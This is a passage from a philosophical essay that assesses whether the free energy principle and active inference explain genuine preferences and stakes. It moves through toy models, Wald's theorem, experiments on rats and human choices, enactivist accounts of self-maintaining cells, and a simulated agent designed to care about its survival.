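### Paths instead of states

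Defenders of the free energy principle have accepted much of their critics' mathematics. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how a system's most likely state moves, but argue that Aguilera and colleagues misread how surprisal and free energy relate at their minima. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, finds Aguilera and colleagues' derivations largely correct but does not think they refute the principle. He agrees that a theory of states is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a theory of *paths* would restore the principle's explanatory power.

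The 2019 monograph already contains the basic idea. Instead of giving each state a probability, the theorist gives one to each whole trajectory. If $f$ is the change that the system's dynamics would produce without noise, $\dot{x}$ is the change that actually occurs, and $\Gamma$ is the strength of the noise, then, leaving out a term that does not matter here,

$$\text{surprisal of a path} = \int \frac{(\dot{x} - f)^2}{4\Gamma}\,dt$$

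Suppose a fox cub should gain 50 grams a day and 4Γ is 2,500. Over ten days, a cub that gains exactly 50 grams a day adds nothing to the surprisal of its path, one that gains 40 grams a day adds 0.4, and one that gains no weight adds 10. Failing to grow is now surprising, so growth and metamorphosis no longer count against the theory. Paths also include history, which Aguilera and colleagues said the averages left out. Hohwy's book relies on later technical work of this kind by Friston and others in 2023, which assigns such a quantity to every existing system.

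Defining preferences by probable paths rather than fixed states does not solve the problem of the person in pain. If an illness normally gets worse, a patient who declines as expected follows a probable path, and a patient who recovers follows a surprising one. The theory now allows preferred states to change over a lifetime, but it still equates what a creature prefers with what usually happens to it.

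### What the species expects

A better answer to the case of pain is that the density describes the species rather than the individual patient. *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) describes set points that an organism acquires through evolution and development. If members of the species are in pain 5 per cent of the time, pain has a surprisal of 3.0 and its absence 0.05. How often this patient is in pain no longer affects those values, and a fever remains surprising even during a week of flu.

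Defining preferred states by what is typical of a species works for many bodily needs, but only if the species as a whole is doing well. In many kinds of fish, nearly all the young die within weeks of hatching, so the typical fish is eaten early. One natural fix is to count only the ancestors of living members, all of whom survived long enough to breed. This is probably the best version of the argument, since natural selection determines which animals count without anyone having to judge which lives went well. However, the preferences then reflect what helped ancestors reproduce and no longer follow from the animal's own persistence, which doesn't require reproduction, since a sterile mule can persist as well as a horse.

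Ancestral success also fails to explain many human preferences. Bruineberg notes that bodily needs do not determine how a philosopher finishes a sentence, and that academic habits can make someone skip dinner to finish a paper. Bruineberg thinks people acquire such preferences by taking part in social practices. But learning what usually happens would not be enough, because the expectations have to be "of an optimal world, not the actual one". Bruineberg quotes Friston's suggestion that one could "marinate an agent in the statistics of an optimal world", a world created by teachers, parents and other members of the species. In that case the learner's density depends on what the teachers already consider optimal. Hohwy still maintains that utility emerges from reducing uncertainty, but argues that value and ethics cannot arise inherently from self-evidencing.

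### A model in what the creature does

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston also change what it means for a creature to have a generative model. On their *enactive* reading, the organism's internal states encode only its current best guess about the world. The organism enacts the generative model, which includes its preferences, by behaving in ways that bring about the regularities the model describes, and nothing in the brain encodes that model. They consider the model normative because it specifies "what ought to be the case" for a creature of a particular kind.

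On this reading, the modeller's P*(o) summarises what foxes act to bring about, and it can be a good or bad summary even though nobody could find a table of preferences inside a fox. The reading also correctly implies that the person in pain prefers to be free of it, because they take tablets, ring clinics and try new treatments to that end, however rarely they succeed.

But the answer now depends on what the person does about pain, not on how often pain occurs. Someone who had given up on treatment could be in pain just as much of the time. An observer would have to intervene, or wait for a change, and see which states the creature works to restore. That is a reasonable way to find out what an animal prefers, but according to step 6, its density alone should be enough.

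Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to preferences. A smoker who wants to stop still smokes on most evenings, and a model fitted to that behaviour could represent smoking as the preferred outcome. To represent the smoker correctly, a modeller has to decide which actions express a preference and which express a habit. Describing preferred states as "what ought to be the case" already assumes that distinction.

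## Telling literal preferences from useful or trivial descriptions

Someone who watches foxes for long enough can write down a P*(o) that summarises what the foxes work to bring about. The same method gives a P*(o) for objects that nobody believes want anything, so anyone who says that foxes really have these preferences has to explain how foxes differ from those objects.

### A ball in a bowl

Imagine a ball in a bowl of syrup that someone is shaking at random. The syrup is thick enough to stop the ball from overshooting the bottom under its own momentum. Its distance from the bottom, $x$, then obeys

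$$dx = -kx\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW$$

The first term is the pull of the slope, which grows with distance, and $k$ sets how steep the bowl is. The second term is the shaking, where $dW$ is a random kick and $T$ sets how hard the kicks are.

After a while, the ball's position settles into a fixed density $p(x)$. To find it, pick any point to the right of the bottom. The slope carries the ball inwards past that point at a rate of $kx\,p(x)$. The kicks carry it outwards on balance, because it is more often just inside the point than just outside, at a rate of $T$ times the steepness with which $p$ falls. In the long run these flows cancel, so

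$$kx\,p(x) = -T\,\frac{dp}{dx}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad -kx = T\,\frac{d\ln p}{dx}$$

Solving for the density $p$ gives a bell curve proportional to $e^{-kx^2/2T}$. The ball's average drift equals $T$ times the slope of the log density. Surprisal is minus the log density, so on average the ball moves in whichever direction lowers its surprisal.

Let $k$ be 1 per second and $T$ be 1 square centimetre per second. When the ball is 2 cm from the bottom, it drifts back at 2 cm per second, and its surprisal is 2 nats higher than at the bottom. If we rename the density P*(x), we can describe the ball as an agent that prefers the bottom, finds the rim surprising and acts to return to the bottom. The same equation describes the animal whose temperature drifted back to 37 °C.

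Suppose someone shakes the bowl four times as hard. The surprisal at 2 cm is then only 0.5 higher than at the bottom. By this measure, the extra noise has cut the ball's "preference" for the bottom to a quarter of what it was, although the bowl is the same shape and the ball still drifts back at 2 cm a second.

The derivation doesn't depend on the shape of the bowl either. It works for any quantity that moves along a line under steady noise and settles into a fixed density.

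### A steam engine's governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor is a good test of whether active inference proper, with its observations, hidden states and precisions, is harder to satisfy than the bare principle. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows, the balls sink and the valve opens. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of skilled regulation that involves no computation.

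Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, wrote an active inference model for it. The governor "observes" the angle of its arms, ψ. In its generative model, this observation is a hidden state plus noise, and the hidden state always heads back to a target angle, ψ₀. Baltieri and his co-authors assume that it does so very fast. The governor's estimate then stays at the target whatever the arms are doing, so it can reduce its prediction error only by acting. What remains is one equation:

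$$\dot{a} = -\sin(\psi_0)\,\frac{c}{I}\,(\psi - \psi_0)$$

Here $c$ is a constant that relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque, and $I$ is the flywheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to changes in speed. Engineers already used this equation to describe how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium. So the governor minimises free energy in the full sense, with a likelihood, a prior and a precision.

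To get the match, Baltieri and his co-authors set the sensory precision equal to $c/I$. Doubling the flywheel's inertia therefore halves the precision, and the model then describes a governor that gives its sensory input half as much weight. They think it would be "simply a category mistake" to look for the generative model inside the machine, because the model's noise terms describe an observer's uncertainty. They also point out that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. The mathematics would then assign preferences to the engine.

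*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between *being* a model and *having* one. From an outside observer's point of view, the governor is best thought of as being a model of its environment, while a brain that implements a generative model and uses it to make inferences has one. We need a way to tell which systems have preferences in the second, stronger sense.

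### Why some preference always fits

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system literally has preferences or can merely be described as if it did, because of a theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A decision rule assigns actions to observations. It is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald's complete class theorem states that, under fairly mild conditions, every admissible rule is the best on average for some prior over those states. Proponents of active inference often cite the theorem as support, since it lets them describe any sensible creature as a Bayesian.

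Suppose an animal bolts whenever the grass rustles and otherwise stays put. In this invented example, the grass rustles with probability 0.9 if a lion is there and 0.3 if there is only wind. A rustle therefore triples the odds of a lion, and silence divides them by seven. The animal's rule is optimal whenever its prior odds of a lion, multiplied by how many times worse it is to be caught than to run for nothing, are between 1/3 and 7.

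One animal thinks a lion is as likely as not to be there, and minds being caught no more than a wasted run. Another thinks the chance of a lion is one in a hundred, but minds being caught 99 times more than a wasted run. For both, multiplying the odds of a lion by how much more the animal minds being caught than a wasted run gives 1, so they bolt at exactly the same moments. Nobody could tell which one minds being caught more by watching them listen and run.

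The opposite rule, bolting at silence and staying put at a rustle, is inadmissible as long as being caught is bad, because it gets the animal caught nine times as often and wastes more than twice as many runs. But an observer who is free to choose how good or bad each outcome is, as well as the prior, can make even this rule optimal by supposing that the animal wants to meet lions and enjoys running when there are none. So the fact that *some* P*(o) makes a creature's behaviour optimal is not evidence of a preference.

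### Three readings of the same model

On a literal reading, something in the system has the role that P*(o) has in the model. Most claims that the brain predicts and prefers, including Hohwy's and Clark's, are literal in this sense. They could be false, because the brain might contain nothing with that role.

On an instrumental reading, the model is the scientist's tool. Thomas van Es defended this reading in 2020, arguing that the literature shifts between treating organisms as users of models and treating them as things scientists model. Mel Andrews, in *The Math is not the Territory*, separates a model's formal structure, such as the free energy principle, from the interpretation given to it. A scientist who uses the principle to make a claim about foxes adds an interpretation, which can be wrong.

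*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) describes the same shift from modelling tool to literal feature of a system. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, a Markov blanket is a tool for identifying which variables someone needs to know in order to infer another. In the free energy literature, it became the physical boundary of an agent. The paper calls these "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and separates "inference with a model" from "inference within a model". A biologist who works out from tracks and droppings where a fox sleeps is inferring with a model. Saying that the fox, behind its own blanket, infers where the voles are places the inference within the model. The success of the mathematics doesn't establish that second claim, which needs further philosophical premises.

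On the trivial reading, the description tells us little because it fits everything. Wolfgang Stegemann puts this bluntly in a reader's comment under Brains' *AI and Agency*, an interview with Friston. He argues that the theory treats systems as if they wanted things and never explains where the wants come from.

Each of these readings can be right about a different object. The trivial reading is right about the ball, where "it prefers the bottom" adds nothing to "the sides slope down". The instrumental reading suits the governor, where Baltieri and his co-authors think the model is useful because it connects control theory, cybernetics and inference. Neither result applies to foxes or people, who might still have something inside them that plays the role of P*(o).

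### Exact, but still "as if"

Friston's papers often use the phrase "as if". In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues that brains perform inference only under an idealisation. Friston replies in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that the phrase marks a mathematical equivalence. An astronomer studying orbits can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity without any approximation, but someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. Similarly, Friston holds that inference exactly describes the activity of large populations of neurons, even though it may not exactly describe a single cell. He thinks this equivalence justifies talking about what a brain's activity is for.

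If the conditions behind the equivalence hold, which Biehl, Aguilera and their co-authors dispute, the reply answers the charge that the description is only a rough likeness. It gives less support for reading preferences literally. The equation for the ball in the bowl is also exact, without needing a finer scale, so if exactness justified attributing purposes to a system, we could attribute them to the ball too.

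The moon is also an odd comparison. An astronomer who ignores the craters leaves out some of the moon's properties and keeps only uncontroversial ones, while someone who describes a brain as inferring and preferring attributes more to it than its movements. Friston himself writes that the equivalence "lends itself to multiple interpretations". He adds that predictive coding, the version that many neuroscientists look for in the cortex, follows only with three further approximations.

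### Mere and adaptive active inference

Some advocates of active inference accept that its description applies to too many systems, and try to identify those for which words like "prefer" are appropriate. *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), by Kirchhoff, Friston, Kiverstein and others, distinguishes *mere* from *adaptive* active inference. A pair of pendulums, which the free energy principle also covers, is an example of the mere kind. An adaptive system models the future, so it can work out what its possible actions would lead to and choose between them.

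This rules out the ball and, less obviously, the governor. The governor is less obvious because it does change its surroundings, but it only responds to the present angle of its arms and never compares one course of action with another.

The standard example on the adaptive side is the simulated bacterium in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Alexander Tschantz, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley, 2020). The bacterium can keep swimming in the same direction or tumble and set off in a random one. It senses whether the concentration of food is rising or falling, and it must learn what its actions do. The modellers gave it a preference for rising concentrations and compared different ways of choosing actions while it learned.

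Agents that only pursued the preference sometimes settled on a wrong model early and never discovered the error, because they had stopped trying alternatives. Tschantz et al. call this a "bad bootstrap". Agents that only sought information learned accurate models, but much of their experience was in situations that didn't help them find food. Agents that used expected free energy, which combines both aims, learned simpler models that were less accurate overall but good for swimming towards food.

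This result about learning shows that a cell *could* be adaptive in the required sense, but a real *E. coli* uses a much simpler mechanism. Its receptors compare the chemical concentration over the last second or so with the concentration a few seconds before, and it tumbles less often when conditions are improving. Nothing in that circuit obviously evaluates two possible futures and chooses between them.

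Watching cells swim up a gradient won't distinguish the two mechanisms. If an experimenter could rig a chamber so that tumbling, not running, carried the cell towards food, the simulated learner would change its habits once it had learned the new consequences, while a cell with only the fixed comparison would go on running when conditions improved and tumbling when they got worse. The distinction between mere and adaptive active inference is therefore reasonable, but it is a claim about mechanism that has to be checked for each system.

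### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023; published in *Neural Computation* in 2025) offers a finer classification. *Reactive* systems respond without anticipating the results. *Sentient* systems choose actions by their predicted sensory consequences, which is ordinary planning by expected free energy. *Intentional* systems also aim at a particular end state, which may be many steps away. The paper's examples are thermostats for reactive behaviour, perhaps insects for sentient and perhaps mammals for intentional. Friston and colleagues deliberately define "sentient" this narrowly and leave open whether it has anything to do with feeling.

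In a 2022 experiment, living neurons in a dish learned to play a version of Pong. Nobody knows what such a culture would find rewarding, so the experimenters gave it unpredictable noise when it missed the ball instead of trying to reward it.

Friston and his co-authors simulated this with an agent that saw a box five units wide and six high as 30 on-or-off signals. At first it didn't know what any of its states looked like or that it could control the paddle, and it missed every ball for about 150 steps. It then began to avoid misses because it was learning that they led to unpredictable input, which raises the ambiguity term of G. Over 512 steps, about two minutes of simulated play, it managed rallies of up to seven hits.

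In a wider, lower box the ball came back faster, and the agent needed to move earlier than its short planning allowed. Its rallies never exceeded four hits. The team then marked the states in which the paddle hits the ball as *intended* states. The agent works backwards from such a state, finding every state that could lead to it in one move, then every state that could lead to those, and so on until it reaches its present state. It then avoids any move that leads off the path. With this addition, it produced rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently by the third minute.

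The gain was larger on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving coloured balls between three pillars into a target arrangement. Both agents looked only one move ahead and had 12 moves for each of 100 problems. The agent with ordinary preferences for the target failed every problem that needed five moves or more. The one that worked backwards solved all 100, including some that needed eight or more.

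In one maze, an agent's intention to reach a certain square conflicted with its preference for white squares over black ones. When it preferred white at odds of about 2.7 to 1, it cut across a black square. At about 55 to 1, it took a route of roughly 20 steps that avoided black squares altogether.

These are real differences in what the programs can do, and planning backwards takes little computation. But the differences come from the method of planning. The modellers still supply the goals, and they compare marking the intended states to telling a child what is expected of her. They insist that no reinforcement learning is involved because the agent receives no reward. That is true, but naming the end state gives the agent a goal just as much as rewarding it for getting there would. In the first simulation nobody named a goal, but the programmers had decided that misses would bring noise.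 If they had sent the noise after every hit instead, the same rule should have taught the agent to miss.

The classes also give odd results if we want to know who cares about what. A satnav that works back from an address to the driver's current position has a precise end state and precise knowledge of how to get from one junction to the next, so it meets the main conditions for intentional behaviour. Friston and his co-authors note that a baby could not act intentionally, by their definition, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states. But it seems clearer that a baby screaming for milk wants something than that a satnav does.

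### Changing a preference on purpose

A better test of whether a preference is literal is to change it and see whether the model predicts what happens next. Similarly, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations* proposes that the hypothesis that a system has a model is justified if it leads to testable predictions nobody would have made without it.

The governor does badly on this test because its target angle depends on the load. The arms settle where the cosine of the angle equals the load divided by $c$, so if the load is half of $c$, they settle at 60 degrees. If the factory connects more machines and the load rises to 0.7 of $c$, they settle at about 46 degrees. An observer who had credited the governor with a preference for 60 degrees now has to credit it with a different one, although nobody has adjusted the governor. Even a thermostat passes the test, because its setting doesn't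 change with the weather, so having a literal target doesn't amount to much.

Experiments on rats support more than a useful or trivial description of preferences. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they then made some rats ill after the rats ate the pellets. They gave the rats the lever again but no pellets, so pressing could not teach them anything new about what it produced. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

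In active inference terms, the illness lowered P*(pellet) without changing the rat's knowledge of the lever, which predicts the drop in pressing. A model in which the rat has only a habit of pressing predicts no drop. Adams later found that rats that had earned five times as many pellets kept pressing almost as before, as a strong habit term would predict. The same intervention therefore shows whether a preference is guiding the behaviour. These results are good evidence that some animals have literal preferences, but they don't favour active inference in particular, because reinforcement learning theories that plan with a model of the world predict them too.

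### Comparing models on human choices

To support active inference itself, an experiment has to find a case where it and its rivals make different predictions. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) found one in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*. The entropy part of the risk term gives an active inference agent a reason to keep its options open even when having more options doesn't improve the outcome.

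Twenty volunteers who had not eaten for at least three and a half hours rated 18 snacks. The experimenters kept the six snacks from the middle of each person's ranking. In each of 300 trials, the volunteer chose between two lotteries that contained one to four different snacks, each equally likely to be the prize. At the end, the volunteer received a snack from one of the chosen lotteries.

Suppose someone likes all six snacks equally, so P* is 1/6 for each. A lottery with one snack has a risk of ln 6, or 1.79, and a lottery with four has a risk of ln 6 − ln 4, or 0.41. With gamma at 1, an active inference agent picks the four-snack lottery four times out of five. An agent that only maximises expected value has no reason to favour either.

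People did favour variety. A regression on their choices found effects of both expected value and the number of snacks, after allowing for each person's attitude to risk. In trials where active inference predicted a clear choice and the value model gave that choice a probability of about half or less, people made the choice active inference predicted 75 per cent of the time. A comparison of regressions favoured the one that included variety, with an exceedance probability of 0.99, though, as in the 2014 study of offers, that figure doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

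The results for individuals are more mixed than the headline. The number of snacks had a significant positive effect on choice for 14 people and no significant effect for three, while another three significantly avoided variety. When the team fitted the full models, the active inference version did better for 15 people, although the difference was negligible for two of them, and the value model did better for five. Active inference leads by 276 points in total, but 182 of those come from a single participant. The team's comparison method is designed to be robust to such outliers, so the conclusion about the majority probably stands. The three people who avoided variety are harder to reconcile with a theory that is supposed to derive the taste for variety from first principles.

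In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in one of the chosen colours. They tended to pick the larger set, although there was nothing to win. Schwartenbeck and his co-authors take this as support for active inference, since the options did not differ in value. People may also just like having more things on the screen. Schwartenbeck and his co-authors acknowledge that a value model with a bonus for variety could explain their findings, but reply that active inference requires the bonus while other theories add it for convenience. That reply is somewhat weaker now that Millidge and others have shown that the free energy principle does not by itself single out G.

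For a literal reading, the most interesting result is the correlation of 0.90 between the model's estimates of how much each person liked each snack and the ratings people gave afterwards. The team made these estimates from people's choices alone. A value model can also recover people's preferences from their choices, but this result shows that P*(o) can refer to something an experimenter can measure independently, which it never could for the ball.

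### What the reviews have found

Studies like this are still rare. In a 2024 review, Rowan Hodson, Marishka Mehta and Ryan Smith found that active inference models tend to fit people's behaviour reasonably well. However, most researchers had used the models to describe differences between individuals or groups, and had not formally compared them with rivals such as reinforcement learning. Given Wald's theorem, a good fit is weak evidence on its own.

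*Prediction in action* reviews studies of action planning, decision-making, motor control and how movement adapts to altered feedback. It identifies six predictions that it regards as unique to active inference, including that people will maximise information when their options are equally valuable and that random exploration will vary with the precision of their beliefs about policies. It judges the support "fragmentary" because most studies were not designed to tell the theories apart. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, are more optimistic and stress how many hypotheses about anatomy and physiology the framework has generated. The two assessments are compatible, because a framework can generate many hypotheses that have not been tested against those of a competing theory.

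Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, explains how verbal accounts avoid being tested. Suppose anxious people perform differently on a task about sensing their own heartbeat. A theorist could say that their prior expectations of threat are too precise or that their bodily signals are not precise enough, and the finding fits both explanations. The experimenter can distinguish them only by intervening, since changing what people expect should matter more if the first is right, and changing the quality of the bodily signal should matter more if the second is. Samara asks theorists to state in advance what is being predicted, what counts as an error, which precision is involved, how the error gets reduced, and at least one result that would favour a rival explanation.

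Explanations that appeal to precision can be more testable than they often are. *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?* (2023) considers brain responses that are larger than the theory predicts, which a defender can explain by saying that precision was high. But raising precision in these models also makes the response arrive sooner and oscillate faster, so high precision can't explain a large response that isn't also early and fast.

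Preferences could be tested in a similar way by combining the rat and snack examples. Suppose someone's ratings give P* values of 0.5 for chocolate, 0.25 for crisps and 0.25 for biscuits, and they choose between certain chocolate and an even chance of crisps or biscuits. With gamma at 1, an active inference agent that minimises risk takes the chocolate half the time, and an agent that maximises expected log preference takes it two times in three. Suppose the person then eats chocolate until they are sick of it, and their new ratings put chocolate at 0.2 and the others at 0.4 each. The active inference agent should now take the chocolate one time in five, and the other agent one time in three. An experimenter could write down all four predictions before the second round of choices begins.

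## Asking what the system stands to lose

If people in an experiment chose snacks exactly as active inference predicts, the result would show that P*(o), the model's distribution over preferred outcomes, describes something real in them. That would not be enough to show that they had anything at stake, because a thermostat also has a real setting and loses nothing when the room is too cold. To explain caring, a theory has to identify what a system itself loses when it misses the states it prefers.

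The most developed answer comes from the *enactive approach*, a school of cognitive science that grew out of attempts by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela to define what makes a cell alive. Enactivists hold that a living thing has something to lose because it consists of processes that would stop if it did not keep them going.

### A cell that rebuilds itself

A bacterium such as *E. coli* has a membrane that holds its contents together. Proteins in the membrane push hydrogen ions out of the cell, and the ions flowing back in drive the production of ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's chemistry. Enzymes use ATP to make new proteins and membrane. If the membrane leaks, ATP production fails, and without ATP the cell cannot repair the membrane.

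*Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) defines three enactive terms. A system has *operational closure* if each of its processes depends on at least one other process in the system and helps to sustain at least one other. Such a system still takes in food and heat from outside. *Precariousness* means that the processes would run down without this mutual support. A system is *autonomous* if it maintains its closure under precarious conditions.

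An autonomous system can die, but that alone does not make one situation better for it than another. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that a cell's closure is all or nothing, so it cannot explain how a living cell can be doing well or badly. He therefore added *adaptivity*, a system's capacity to regulate its own state and its interactions with its surroundings so that it turns away from a course that would end in its breakdown. A bacterium that swims towards sugar while it still has reserves is adaptive in this sense.

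An invented example shows what precariousness adds to an ordinary need for fuel. Suppose a bacterium loses a tenth of its sugar transporters every hour and replaces none of them while it starves. It needs a fifth of its normal sugar intake to keep its other processes running, and it makes new transporters only from what is left over. After ten hours without sugar, 35 per cent of the transporters remain. If sugar then returns, the cell takes in 35 per cent of the normal amount, which is enough to run those processes and rebuild its transporters. After 20 hours only 12 per cent remain. The cell can then no longer take in enough to keep those processes running, even with sugar all around it, so the rest of its transporters decay too.

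The receptors that detect sugar and the proteins that drive the cell's swimming also decay, so a starving bacterium loses what it uses to look for food.

### A Markov blanket is not a membrane

Some advocates of the free energy principle think their mathematics already covers all this. They treat the membrane as the cell's Markov blanket, and in 2021 Ramstead, Friston and two co-authors called it "fairly straightforward" to show that a Markov blanket expresses operational closure in statistical terms. Di Paolo and colleagues think this confuses the two, because a Markov blanket concerns which variables carry information about which others, whereas operational closure concerns which processes keep which others going.

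Their counterexample is a crystal that forms in a supersaturated solution. The crystal organises itself, holds together and lasts, but once formed it does nothing to regenerate itself. Friston's systems resemble the crystal in this respect. The theorist assumes a blanket, and once the system reaches its steady state, no part of it has to produce any other part. Friston himself acknowledged in 2013 that minimising entropy is not enough to distinguish a living thing from a petrified stone.

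The blanket also limits how the world can affect a system, because every outside influence has to pass through the sensory states. Di Paolo and colleagues list influences that don't seem to work this way, such as ionising radiation and gravity. A cosmonaut's bones lose density in weightlessness, but not because the body receives information that its bones should be lighter. Similarly, a glass of water quenches thirst in a way that useful information cannot. A defender might redraw the blanket to include these influences, so Di Paolo and colleagues call this a challenge to the principle, not a contradiction.

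They do claim that adaptive acts and the steady-state assumption contradict each other over history. An adaptive act, as they define it, changes the system's parameters, its ties to its surroundings, and sometimes the variables needed to describe it. When an infant progresses from crawling to walking, a model of the muscle movements in crawling does not generate those of walking, although it could learn them once walking has become regular. The steady-state assumption, by contrast, fixes the probability of every state, and a system that returns to its steady state eventually retains no trace of how it got there.

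A defender could treat a whole life as one steady state in which the creature switches between established patterns. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that every activity would then be statistically routine, which does not fit learning something new, such as driving. The defender could instead assume a steady state only within each pattern, but then the theory does not explain what triggers a change of pattern or what makes the change go well or badly. They add that they have not proved that future versions of the principle must fail, and that they do not object to scientists using its models to analyse data.

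The argument from history is strong against the claim that one steady state can describe a human life, but it has less to do with stakes. Bacteria in a laboratory vessel with a constant supply of nutrients could grow and divide in the same way for days, doing nothing new, and they would still die if someone cut off the supply. They have something to lose because they have to keep producing themselves, so the comparison with the crystal is the better argument here.

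### Nave on stability

Self-production is also central to the philosopher Kathryn Nave's argument. Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) examines how the free energy principle formalises the drive for self-preservation as a requirement that a living system keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. Nave thinks this describes a thing that is stable until something disturbs it. A ship's autopilot, for example, has nothing to correct until wind or current pushes the ship off course. But a cell would fall apart even in perfectly calm surroundings if it stopped working.

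In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), Nave uses the example of a robot to explain the difference. The robot seeks the sun to charge its solar panels, and the panels power its search, so its processes depend on one another in a circle. After a week in the dark it stops, but all its parts are still there, and it starts up again when light returns. In a cell, the structure also depends on the processes.

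To make this precise, Nave uses the idea of *constraint closure*, which the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio helped to develop. A constraint is a structure that narrows what a process can do and thereby makes something new happen. A cylinder makes an expanding gas push a piston, and an enzyme speeds up a reaction. A system has constraint closure when the processes that its constraints channel also rebuild those constraints. An engine lacks it because the gas does nothing to rebuild the cylinder. *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave's 2022 doctoral thesis, concludes that only systems that must keep finding energy to rebuild themselves in this way have their own existence as a goal.

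Nave is looking for a kind of error that is an error *for* the system, judged by a standard that no outsider imposes and that the system isn't free to choose. Someone who believed that their body should be at 30 °C would be wrong by this standard, and would die as a result. Nave grants that the free energy principle seems at first to provide such a standard, because it identifies a creature with certain features that have to stay the same. But creatures survive large changes in their features. Nave mentions a claim in the free energy literature that such a change amounts to the death of the organism, and replies that a theory should explain what persists through the change, so that we can tell adapting from dying.

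Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, argue that instability has a positive role because a living system that becomes disorganised can reorganise in ways that nobody could have listed in advance. On this view, an organism that resisted every departure from its usual pattern would lose its capacity to become something new.

Nave's criticism needs some qualification, because the steady states in Friston's theory are non-equilibrium ones. Energy can keep flowing through the system, as it does through a candle flame, so the theory does not treat living things as inert. But Friston has acknowledged that the problem of defining a blanket for something that constantly exchanges its matter is unsolved. The safer conclusion is that the principle may describe systems that rebuild themselves, but it also covers systems that don't, so satisfying it is not evidence that a system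 has something to lose.

Nave's positive account is also more of a definition than a discovery. Nave argues that one can tell without any experiment, just from how a machine is constructed, that it lacks the properties of a system with constraint closure, and acknowledges that many people disagree. Even if Nave is right, a further argument is needed to show that having stakes consists in constraint closure. Someone who thinks that only a creature with feelings can lose anything could accept everything Nave says about cells and still deny that a bacterium has stakes.

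The account is also least developed for the most complicated human concerns. Nave says that an enormous amount of work remains to extend it from single cells to animals with nervous systems. Parents who buy life insurance care about what will happen after they die, and it is not obvious how an account that starts with a cell maintaining its leaking membrane would explain that concern.

### Whether the two theories need each other

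Kiverstein and colleagues want to combine the enactive approach with active inference. They think the enactive approach correctly explains where values come from but lacks formal models of this, while active inference has the models but does not explain why anything matters to the systems it models.

Kiverstein and colleagues propose giving each process in a living system its own Markov blanket and its own set of probable states. One process enables another when its actions keep the other in those states. In the bacterium, the membrane proteins would keep the enzymes supplied with ATP, and the enzymes would keep the membrane intact. If every process enables another, the whole network maintains itself. They present this as a sketch and leave the formal models to future research.

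In a 2022 commentary, Nave objected that a scientist can place a Markov blanket around an organism only after working out how the organism is organised. Kiverstein and colleagues rightly reply that Nave's own description of organisms, as unstable structures stabilised only by their own activity, fits their proposal. But in the proposal, the modeller begins with a list of processes that keep one another going and then draws the blankets around them. The blankets therefore represent this mutual dependence without explaining it, which was Nave's point.

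Kiverstein and colleagues answer the argument from history by appealing to *metastability*, the tendency of some systems to move between patterns of activity without settling into any. An agent that balances exploring against pursuing its preferences has to let its uncertainty rise for a while. They argue that such an agent would have to be metastable, so what it does next would depend on the path it had taken. This accounts for changes between patterns the system already has, but Di Paolo and colleagues were also asking about an agent that acquires a new pattern.

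Kiverstein and colleagues also say that critics take the mathematics too literally. A model can idealise a creature as having a steady state and still represent it truthfully, on average and over time. Di Paolo and colleagues compare this sort of defence to a theory that assumes the Earth is flat, which works well over short distances but can't be used to find out where it stops working. The idealised models can still be useful, but some other theory has to determine when they apply, and Kiverstein and colleagues would presumably name the enactive one. The combined theory uses active inference to describe how a creature pursues what it needs and the enactive approach to explain why it needs anything.

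They also hope that an artificial agent without a metabolism could acquire stakes by forming habits. A habit such as a morning coffee or cigarette depends on processes in the brain, the muscles and the surroundings, and these depend on the person repeating the habit. If the person stops, the habit fades, so it is both closed and precarious. A robot with such habits would judge situations by whether they let it continue those habits. But when a smoker quits, the habit disappears and the smoker is better off. A pattern can therefore be closed and precarious without its disappearance being a loss to anyone.

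Kiverstein and colleagues raise another difficulty for their own account. Their main example of an adaptive agent, the simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food, has no material body and exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings. Like a simulated storm, which is not wet, the bacterium may model an autonomous system without being one.

### An agent designed to give a damn

The most ambitious answer to that difficulty comes from the neuropsychologist Mark Solms and a team based mainly in Cape Town. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they designed to have "skin in the game" and, in Haugeland's phrase, to "give a damn". Grimbly and Kuske, who simulated the forager on the six-by-six grid, are co-authors. Like the forager, this agent has three competing needs.

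The agent's body is a simulation. Separate parts of the software track the true state of the body and of its surroundings. At every step they send the agent a limited set of readings, and the agent sends back an action. These two channels form its Markov blanket. The agent consists of a generative model and its current beliefs, including its confidence in each policy. It updates them using only its past readings and the preferences its designers gave it.

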